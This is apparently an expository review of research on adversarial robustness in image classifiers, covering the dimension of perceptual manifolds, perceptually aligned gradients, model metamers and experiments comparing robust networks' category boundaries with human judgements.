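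A likely reason is that the two kinds of network produce different changes to an image. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* says that networks that fail to control neurons tend to alter fine detail, and that neurons respond less to such detail. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes the pictures made with adversarially trained networks as more "shape-like" and those made with other networks as more "texture-like".

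Robust networks still differ from the visual system. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with two visual areas in macaques, using a measure based on the decisions each system's activity supports. The robust networks were very similar to one another but not to the monkey brain. Gaziv and colleagues' macaque study also found that its robust network overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond. If a search using a robust network turns up a small change that alters people's answers, that result holds regardless of the network's faults, but if the search turns up nothing, there may still be a small change that would alter them.

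### The stability a network would have to match

The table puts the main results on one scale, for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The second column assumes that the change is spread evenly.

| Length of change | Grey levels per value, out of 255 | What happens at this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | People barely beat guessing when asked whether a picture has changed |
| 4 | 2.6 | Monkey neurons respond to the wrong category as if to their favourite |
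| 6.1 | 4 | The longest change allowed by the usual ImageNet budget, 4/255 in ℓ∞ |
| 9 | 6 | People begin to give a chosen wrong answer on more than 10% of trials |
| 30 | 20 | People give a chosen wrong answer on about 60% of trials |
| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two photographs |

(The 10% in the fourth row is an effect of the changes, even though guessing gives 11%, because people seldom guess when a picture is clear. The ordinary network's changes never reached that level at lengths up to 30.)

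Human concepts have boundaries near ordinary photographs, but these are much farther away than the boundaries of ordinary networks. In Ford and colleagues' example, a change of length 0.189 made an ImageNet network call a panda a poodle. That is about a fiftieth of the length at which people began to give a chosen wrong answer. People's labels are stable under changes of length 1, which is further evidence that photographs do not fit the cube theorem. Under that theorem, 99% of the images in ten evenly spread classes would be within 0.72 of another label.

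To match people, a network should keep its label through the short changes that people ignore, but often switch as changes approach a length of 30. Ordinary networks fail the first requirement. A network that still labeled an image "dog" after most people had begun to call it "frog" would be as wrong as the digit classifier that kept its label after Tramèr and colleagues had redrawn the digit. Where people's answers are divided, the network that best matches them would be uncertain.

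Robust networks have come within about a factor of two of people in how much an image must change before they classify it differently. But their boundaries may lie in different places from people's. Reznik and colleagues found images on which people largely agreed with one another, while robust networks predicted people's answers no better than chance.

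## How many unrecognisable images does a network assign to a concept?

Most images in the cube look like static, and people would not give them a label. If a network confidently classifies some of this static as "cat", its concept of a cat differs from the human one, even if it labels every photograph correctly.

Researchers have known for over a decade that networks can assign unrecognisable images to a concept with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random noise, altered pixels at random and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence. A digit classifier soon gave noise-like pictures 99.99% confidence as each of the ten digits. The search was less effective on an ImageNet network, whose median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. When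 the search produced regular patterns instead of independent pixels, the median rose to 88.11%. The team also retrained the digit classifier to put these pictures in a separate class, but the search kept finding new pictures that fooled it.

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues went further and argued that an ordinary network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction of the cube, while the human one extends in very few. They called this mismatch exponential misalignment and argued that it causes adversarial examples.

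### Sampling a class from noise

Their name for the set of pictures that a network assigns to a class c with high confidence is the perceptual manifold:

$$PM_c=\{x\in[0,1]^n:\;p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here p(c | x) is the network's confidence that picture x belongs to class c. To find members of this set, the team started from random noise and used gradient ascent until the confidence in c passed 90%. Gradient ascent takes small steps like those of an attack, but it raises the confidence in c and has no perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, the team collected up to a million pictures per class.

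They then estimated the dimension of each collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ<sub>i</sub> of the pictures along their principal components:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance. Multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it depends on the shape of the collection, not on its overall spread.

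The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the dimension d from the ratio of each picture's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first is 1.1<sup>−d</sup>, which is 83% for d = 2, 15% for d = 20 and practically zero for d = 500. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, so for high dimensions it gives only a lower bound.

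### The measured dimensions

| Pictures and network | Dimensions of the cube | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours | Same measures for photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 | about 10 and 24 |
| 32 × 32 pictures, CLIP | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | about 10 and 22 |
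| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 |
| 224 × 224 pictures, CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the team defined a text's perceptual manifold as all pictures that score at least 0.6 against it. Photographs usually score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. After gradient ascent, noise scored above 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and also for a string of random letters. The manifold for the random letters had a dimension indistinguishable from those for the real descriptions.

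Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks looked like real objects. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, from classes with ratios of 307 and 289.

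Even in robust networks, the directions in which samples varied most overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance. The balance between coarse and fine detail changed more clearly with robustness. In photographs, coarse patterns carry much more of the variation than fine ones. Samples from ordinary networks varied equally at every scale, like white noise, while samples from more robust networks fell between white noise and photographs.

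### From dimension to distance

To connect these dimensions with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues use a model in which a class fills a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the cube's n directions. The ellipsoid's centre is a random point of the cube. A random picture differs from that centre by an amount with variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in each coordinate. In the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, the picture has to cover the whole difference, which adds (n − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the picture only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. If we treat the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance is about

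$$\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right)^2$$

For n = 3,072, the team drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. The squared distance from a random picture to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is then about 500, nearly as large as the squared distance to another random picture. The team reports a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)<sup>2</sup>, or about 11, whereas the reported value is 50. They differ because an ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, unlike a ball, is narrow in many directions. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported value is right and the approximation is poor at this end.

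Adversarial examples do not follow from either number. The CIFAR-10 budget allows each value to change by at most 8/255, so the longest allowed change has a squared length of about 3, or a length of about 1.7. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, which is about four times as long. Spread evenly, a change of that length would alter every value by about 33 grey levels out of 255.

In the model, size also matters as much as dimension. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions is at a squared distance of about 468 from a random picture, nearly the same as the 470 for an ellipsoid with the team's radii that extends in only 250 directions. The full-dimensional ellipsoid comes close to everything because it is enormous. Its volume is more than 10<sup>250</sup> times that of the cube, which contains every possible picture, even though the team chose its radii to match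 their estimate of an ordinary network's perceptual manifold.

In real networks, gradient ascent moved pictures a squared distance of about 600 from their starting noise for the lowest-dimensional classes and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. So ordinary networks have confident regions much closer to random noise than the ellipsoid model predicts, and the model doesn't explain why.

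### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

If gradient ascent hardly changes the noise images it starts from, the measured dimension of the finished samples will be that of the noise, whatever the shape of the region they landed in.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is 3,072 for CIFAR-10-sized pictures. A limited sample gives a lower figure. From the formula that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive for this bias, the ratio measured from N pictures of noise in n dimensions should satisfy

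$$\frac{1}{PR}\approx\frac1N+\frac1n$$

A million pictures of pure noise should therefore score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the two ordinary networks. CLIP's figure is slightly higher, at over 135,000, but a somewhat larger sample would explain the difference. The other estimate has the same problem. A rough calculation of the distances between random pictures gives 450 to 500 for a million noise pictures, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored at least 500.

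A critic reported on a personal blog that starting instead from pictures of one plain colour gave about 3 dimensions by the participation ratio and about 13 by nearest neighbours. Plain colours vary in only three ways, the amounts of red, green and blue, so this estimate also seems to describe the starting pictures. The post is informal and its writer calls it an early version. But we should expect a thousandfold difference from a change of starting point if sampling barely changes the pictures.

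Two of the 2026 team had earlier used a method that avoids this difficulty. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training photograph, allowed it to change only along d random directions, and searched this slice of the cube for a picture that the network assigned to a different class with 50% confidence. Two flat sets generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space, so in three dimensions a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. By the same rule, a class that a random d-dimensional slice reliably reaches has a dimension of about n − d. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions were usually enough, so every class had a dimension above 3,000. Choosing the starting pictures from other distributions made no difference.

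So the high dimension in ordinary networks doesn't come only from the starting noise. But this method counts a region as high-dimensional if it looks large from the starting picture, and it produced the opposite trend. Classes had higher dimension in networks that coped better with random noise and other common corruptions, in wider networks, and in networks trained on more pictures. Fort and colleagues tested resistance to these corruptions instead of attacks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that lower dimension doesn't always indicate a better network, and that the answer depends on which dimension we measure.

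### High dimension can mean little volume

The word "exponential" is based on the idea that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the volume of a cube with sides shorter than 1 shrinks exponentially with dimension, so a localised class can be wide and still have a tiny volume.

A set can also lie near almost every picture while filling almost none of the cube. Consider a narrow band around the boundary of Dai and Gifford's brightness rule. Half of all random pictures are within about 0.20 of it. The band is thin in only one direction, so its participation ratio is about 3,071 out of 3,072, but we can make its volume as small as we like by narrowing it. The blog post's writer raises the same objection using thin tubes and clouds of dust, but suspects that the networks' regions do have a lot of volume.

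A network can't be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so its perceptual manifolds don't overlap. On average, each fills at most a tenth of the cube when there are ten classes, and at most a thousandth for ImageNet's 1,000. Yet every class tested on the ordinary networks had an estimated dimension close to that of the whole cube.

Volume is also easier to estimate than dimension. It is the chance that a random picture belongs to the set, so researchers can estimate it by running a network on many pictures of noise and counting the confident labels. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports a small test of this kind on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier. On 100 pictures of random noise, the top label, "kite", received an average confidence of only 8%. A test of one network on 100 pictures isn't conclusive, and it can't detect a share much below 1%. But it suggests that confident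 regions lie near the noise without containing much of it.

Counting pictures doesn't distinguish machines from people either, because both accept astronomical numbers of pictures as cats. With 256 levels for each value, there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible CIFAR-10-sized pictures, so a class that filled only 10<sup>−1,000</sup> of the cube would still contain over 10<sup>6,000</sup> of them. For people, changing each value in a single cat photograph by at most one grey level gives around 10<sup>1,465</sup> versions that a person could not tell apart. A useful comparison would be between the share of the cube that a network calls "cat" and the share that people do, but nobody has measured either.

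### Photographs are only part of the human concept

Salvatore and colleagues use photographs of a class to represent the human perceptual manifold. But people also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and through heavy interference, and a collection of photographs includes hardly any of these. The faint changes described in the previous paragraph are enough to give the human set a positive width in every direction, so strictly speaking it has all 3,072 dimensions. Any network's perceptual manifold that contains at least one picture also has all 3,072, because the network's confidence changes continuously and stays above 90% in a small neighbourhood of that picture.

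Noise affects the two estimates differently. Chun and colleagues warn that nearest-neighbour methods are highly sensitive to it, because it changes the short distances they depend on. The participation ratio changes little with faint noise but rises sharply with strong noise. If a class of photographs has a ratio of 10, for example, adding noise until it makes up half of the total variance raises the ratio to about 40. If noise makes up four-fifths, the ratio reaches about 230.

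People can tolerate that much noise if it surrounds the object instead of covering it. The blog describes pictures built this way and reports that both estimates put the human set at about 250 dimensions. This equals the participation ratio of the most robust networks, but the match is not evidence of alignment, because the result depends on how much noise the experimenter chose to add. The result does show that 10 or 20 dimensions is far too low for all the images that people would call a cat.

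Even for photographs, the participation ratio has varied between studies. Fort and colleagues gave a ratio of 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the 2026 paper. The higher number can't be right under the usual definition, because Fort and colleagues also found that 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, which limits the ratio to 98/0.9<sup>2</sup>, or about 121. The lower figure is therefore more believable for photographs.

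### Looking outward from photographs

A more direct way to study fragility is to measure the region around real pictures, where attacks take place. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each picture, they found the shortest change that altered the network's label, then repeatedly found the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random combinations of these directions.

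The distance to the boundary grew only slowly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions as well. So the errors near a photograph fill a large, continuous region rather than a rare, thin spike, which would have shown up in only one or two directions. In an ordinary network, the change needed to reach the boundary was too small to notice even in the fiftieth direction. In an adversarially trained network, the boundary was farther away and flatter, and the changes became visible at about the twentieth direction. The training method affected these distances much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

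This result supports the view that errors spread in many directions, and it doesn't depend on starting from noise. But 50 directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available. The search also looks for the closest errors first, so it cannot show how many of the remaining directions lead to errors at a similar distance.

### Does robustness require a lower dimension?

A weaker version of the trend across the 18 networks survives these objections. When a network resists small changes to photographs, gradient ascent also has to change random noise more before the network becomes confident. The team checked this by starting from photographs as well as from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. The correlation is informative because adversarial training uses only altered versions of training pictures and might not have affected how networks respond to noise.

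The dimension may drop largely because pictures that travel farther keep less of their original noise, which lowers the participation ratio. If so, dimension and distance measure much the same thing, and the correlation between them is weak support for the geometric explanation.

The confidence threshold also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident about test pictures they classify correctly, while robust networks are typically 60–70% confident. A 90% threshold therefore includes typical examples of a class for ordinary networks, but only unusually strong ones for robust networks. This may be part of the reason the samples from robust networks travelled farther and looked more like real animals. Setting each network's threshold to its usual confidence on photographs would test this.

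Salvatore and colleagues make the stronger claim that networks cannot become robust without matching the dimension of human concepts. A correlation can't establish this, and it is not true of all possible classifiers. We can build a counterexample from a classifier that is robust on photographs. We keep its answers on every picture that an attack could reach from a test photograph, then divide the rest of the cube into ten bands of brightness and give each band a different label with full confidence. Robust accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on pictures near the test photographs. But each class now includes a broad band of static that extends in nearly all 3,072 dimensions.

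Conversely, a fragile network could begin with a filter that detects static and assigns it the same low confidence for every label. The network's perceptual manifolds would exclude the noise that dominated the original samples, but attacks on photographs would work as well as before.

Ordinary training would not produce either of these classifiers, so the claim could still be true of the networks people normally train. But one network in the published results is a partial exception. It had 43% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its displayed samples were recognisable. Considerable robustness is therefore compatible with very high dimension, at least in some classes.

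To test whether dimension is a cause, researchers would have to lower it by some means other than adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues propose reducing the dimension through new training methods, but all their evidence comes from existing networks, none of which was explicitly trained to reduce it.

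## Does robust training give a network human-like concepts?

The only information adversarial training takes from people is the correct labels and a perturbation budget small enough that the labels should not change. Its effects go well beyond that budget. Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to design the pictures that steered people's answers, and when Salvatore and colleagues sampled images from the most robust networks, noise sometimes turned into a recognisable animal. Perhaps learning to ignore changes that are invisible to people also teaches a network to use the features people see.

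### Gradients that look like objects

The gradient of a class score has one number for every colour value in the picture, so we can display it as a picture too. For an ordinary network it looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that for a robust network it tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object. Researchers call this a perceptually aligned gradient. Many also use the term for a related effect, which is that a picture starts to look like a cat if we repeatedly change it in the direction of a robust network's gradient for "cat".

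The two-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues suggests why. Its most accurate classifier gives a weight of 1 to a visible difference between the classes and a weight of 40 to a faint one, so more than 99.9% of the gradient's squared length comes from the faint difference. Robust training shrinks the larger weight most, which turns the gradient towards the visible difference.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general account. They treat natural pictures as a thin, curved surface inside the cube, usually called the data manifold. At any photograph, a few directions run along this surface to other natural pictures, and all the others lead off it. If we add a little random noise u to a photograph x, the class score f changes by about ∇f·u, and the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient.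 If we keep only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, only that part of the gradient matters. For very small noise, this gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

So a network hardly reacts to noise off the surface if and only if its gradient runs along the surface. A random gradient would be very unlikely to do this. If a CIFAR-10 photograph could vary naturally in 30 of its 3,072 directions, about 99% of a random gradient's squared length would be in directions off the surface.

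Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should leave a network more sensitive along the surface than off it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the rest of the training objective. The network has to stay sensitive along the surface to tell the classes apart, but there are no training pictures off the surface, so it can lose sensitivity in those directions without classifying the training pictures any worse.

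They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with increasing emphasis on robustness. At first, sensitivity to changes off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still more emphasis, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared each network's gradients with the directions that a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) would use to make a picture more typical. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate robustness. A network can therefore be too robust to have human-like gradients. This fits the behavior of Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier, which kept the same label after one digit had been changed into another.

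The team's example gradients fit this pattern, but the resemblance scores came from LPIPS, a similarity measure computed from another network's activations, and not from human raters. The claim that the network loses nothing is also overstated, because robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. This is probably because faint but predictive features do vary between natural pictures. These features belong to the surface, even if it is extremely thin in those directions, and removing them lowers accuracy.

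Robustness and aligned gradients seem to promote each other. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ganz and colleagues in which training a network towards aligned gradients made it more robust. The method in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) makes practical use of the effect by adversarially training a classifier so that its gradient can guide images towards a chosen class.

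### From activations back to a picture

A gradient describes how a network responds to one small change in a picture. To compare what networks retain about a whole picture, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the method Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild their training pictures. They adjusted one photograph until its activations in the last layer before the class scores nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph.

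With an ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked like the first photograph, even though its activations almost matched those of the second. With a robust network, the adjusted picture came to look like the second photograph, whatever picture the team started from. This happened even with photographs of classes that were not in the training data. When the team limited how far the first photograph could change, the robust network's activations got close to those of the second only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

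Engstrom and colleagues also changed pictures to raise the activity of one unit at a time. In robust networks this added recognisable features, and the same unit added the same kind of feature to different pictures. They see robust training as a way to make a network ignore differences that don't matter. People ignore small pixel changes, so a network that has to ignore them too is more likely to rely on the features people use.

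In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust classifier's gradients to generate pictures of a chosen class. They measured the results with the Inception Score, which is high when another network labels the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. The pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

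The second measure is probably fairer. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the network that computes the Inception Score may be too confident about them. The starting points also helped, because the team drew them from a bell-curve distribution with the average and pixel correlations of the class's real photographs, which gave each one typical colours and a rough layout. The classifier still had to supply the recognisable details, and it did so despite being only 45% accurate. This suggests that producing a class's recognisable details and labelling photographs correctly are partly separate abilities.

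In the same study, the team trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, hoping to turn one animal into the other by following the gradient. Some of the robust classifiers had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. A small perturbation can't remove a large, easily visible background, so adversarial training doesn't discourage its use. It would not fix the classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them either.

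### Robust features as a measure of similarity

If robust features resemble the ones people use, then distance between them should measure visual similarity better than distance between pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) uses distance between robust features to explain the decisions of ordinary classifiers. A counterfactual explanation shows how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The smallest such change measured in pixels is an adversarial example, which doesn't help a person understand the decision.

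Their method starts with a path of generated pictures that leads from the original to an example of the other class. It then adjusts the path to reduce

$$E=\frac12\sum_i\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\Delta t}\,\big\|h_k(x_{i+1})-h_k(x_i)\big\|^2$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th picture on the path, h<sub>k</sub> gives the activations in layer k of a robust network, w<sub>k</sub> corrects for the layer's size, and Δt is the length of a step. A path with a low E changes gradually in every one of these layers. Finally, the method pulls the end of the path back towards the original for as long as the classifier still gives the new label. On three collections of pictures, this produced more meaningful changes than earlier methods did. Distances based on an ordinary network's features failed because the search could find adversarial pictures even among the generator's realistic-looking outputs.

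*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that such distances match human judgement. The researchers used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The pictures differ in things like pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. The researchers further trained existing networks so that an attacked picture would produce nearly the same output as the clean picture had in the original network. This training used no human judgements of similarity.

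| Network | Agreement with people, original | Agreement with people, robust version | Original, under attack | Robust version, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 1.1% | 72.2% |

(The attacks changed the reference picture by at most 4/255 per colour value. DINO is a network trained on pictures without labels.)

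Robust training removed about 40% of the smaller CLIP network's disagreements with people on unaltered pictures. The gain for DINO was small, perhaps because it already agreed with people more often. Robust training usually makes networks less accurate at naming objects, but here it improved their agreement with people on both unaltered and attacked pictures. A faint texture can help a network name an object but is little help in predicting which pictures look alike to a person.

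### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Engstrom and colleagues judged their recovered pictures by eye. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used a similar procedure in an experiment on people. A model metamer is a synthetic picture that produces nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural picture does. The researchers started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. Every later layer then matched too, so the network gave the metamer the natural picture's label. Participants saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories for it.

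A robust network should give the same label to pictures that people can't tell apart, whereas the metamer test checks whether people give the same label to pictures that the network can't tell apart. A network can be robust and still fail the metamer test. For example, Dai and Gifford's rule for telling bright pictures from dark ones is about as robust as a classifier can be, but if it keeps only the total brightness, a photograph of a cat and a patch of static with the same total brightness are metamers.

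Metamers made from the early layers of ordinary networks closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's accuracy fell with metamers from later layers, and for the last layers it was near chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. Metamers from the last layers were no easier to recognise when the networks were trained on much larger datasets or without labels. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise spoken words.

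Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all five of the robust vision networks in the main experiment. Training on random noise of the same size did not. To test whether the benefit came only from removing fine grain, the team also smoothed an ordinary network's metamers. This helped, but less than adversarial training did. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The forced choice among 16 categories probably also made them seem more recognisable than they were, since people can sometimes choose correctly from a badly distorted picture.

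The team then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary network, but did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 layers of different vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Each ordinary network seems to discard information in its own way, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

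More robust networks did not clearly produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so this is weak evidence against a link.

Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that had similar measured robustness. One began with a fixed imitation of the brain's first visual area. The other blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, and people recognised its metamers much more often. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to exclude networks with the imitation visual area because AutoAttack could not run on them properly, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated these networks'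 robustness. If so, the network with the less recognisable metamers may also have been less robust, which makes the comparison less convincing.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, altered photographs step by step until people could tell them from the originals, using a robust ResNet-50 only to choose the directions of change. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones. The researchers conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in late layers. The two findings are compatible because late layers can discard differences that people see while early layers respond to differences that people miss. Kamao and colleagues' comparison is more tentative because it depends on how they scaled the changes in each layer.

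### Human-likeness and robustness across 118 networks

If robustness and human-like vision generally went together, networks that score well on one should score well on the other. Hoak and colleagues tested this with 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests for comparing networks with biological vision. They used 106 of the tests, which compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, compare its answers with human behaviour, or measure its performance on engineering tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.25/255 to 1/255.

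Average scores predicted robust accuracy poorly. The neural tests explained at most 13% of the variation between networks, and the engineering tests explained up to 27%. The behavioural tests explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest budget. On many individual behavioural tests, networks that behaved more like people tended to have lower robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

A few tests had much stronger positive correlations, and the top six all involve texture in some way. Some compare networks with the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others show the network a picture with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, and check whether it answers by shape, as people usually do. It makes sense that networks that rely on shape are harder to attack, since a small perturbation can imitate a fine texture more easily than it can move an outline. The highest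 of 106 correlations will partly reflect luck, but luck is less likely to put several tests of the same property at the top.

A preference for shape is not enough to make a network's vision human-like, though. Feather and colleagues made metamers from two networks trained on pictures with misleading textures, which pushes a network towards using shape. People found these metamers no easier to recognise than those from standard networks. Metamer recognisability was also at best weakly related to how well a network predicted brain responses. "Human-like" seems to cover several properties that can vary separately.

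Hoak and colleagues' largest perturbation budget is a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. They chose small budgets because most networks in the collection would otherwise have scored close to zero. Their correlations therefore provide little evidence about differences between strongly robust networks.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. Golan and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 with small pictures in the style of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues reported that when an ordinary network and a robust one labelled an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks gave different labels, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. This shows a mismatch between robust networks and people, but it is little evidence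 that they draw the boundary between two animals differently, because the image seems to contain neither animal.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a version with recognisable images. They searched among the outputs of BigGAN instead of adjusting pixels. For each image, 128 numbers determined the details and two more set the mixture of two classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. It favoured images that one robust network confidently assigned to one of these classes and another robust network to the other.

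The team used four robust ImageNet networks and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. They used three images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two labels the networks had given each image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

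Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6–51.3% of judgements about images designed to make it and another network disagree, which is about the rate expected from guessing. In comparison, a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0–52.6% of the time.

The design guarantees an average of 50%. If one network answers "lion" and the other "race car", and a person has to choose one of these labels, the person always agrees with exactly one network. The two networks' agreement rates on their shared images therefore add up to 100%. The four published rates are 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which add up to exactly 200%. Restricting the analysis to images on which all ten people agreed doesn't avoid the problem, because their choice still matches exactly one network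 in each pair.

The design fixes the four networks' combined agreement at 200%, but not how it is divided among them. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, that network scored 85.5–87.9%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. So the experiment shows that none of the four stands out as close to human, but it can't show how far robust networks in general are from people. Two people would also average 50% agreement with everybody else on images built to divide them.

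A second score gives more weight to confident answers and doesn't force the four networks' average to equal chance. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, so they were slightly more confident when people agreed with them. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The team also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, none of which was used to make the images. Their agreement with people could have been anything from 0 to 100%, so this test is much more informative. On average, the networks agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of judgements (range 60.7–73.2%), while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks beat chance by 17 points and people beat it by 31.

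These images are hard for robust networks, because whatever label a person gives one of them, at least one robust network had labelled it differently. Networks with similar designs and training may share some of those errors, so the gap on ordinary photographs should be smaller. However, the images were not especially hard for people, who mostly agreed about them. The comparison therefore shows that robust networks place some boundaries where people don't, but it exaggerates how often this matters.

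The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they do not share a single "robust" version of these concepts that differs from the human one. Their errors seem to overlap somewhat, since two networks would agree on only about 60% of images if each departed from the human majority independently and all images were equally hard.

Among these networks, neither accuracy under attack nor accuracy on unaltered photographs was significantly related to agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues infer that we shouldn't expect better scores on RobustBench to bring better agreement with people. But the study tested only 17 networks, all already fairly robust, so it can't rule out a moderate relation. It also included no networks without robust training, so it doesn't show whether robust training moves a network's boundaries closer to human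 ones. Earlier results from Golan and colleagues suggest that it does.

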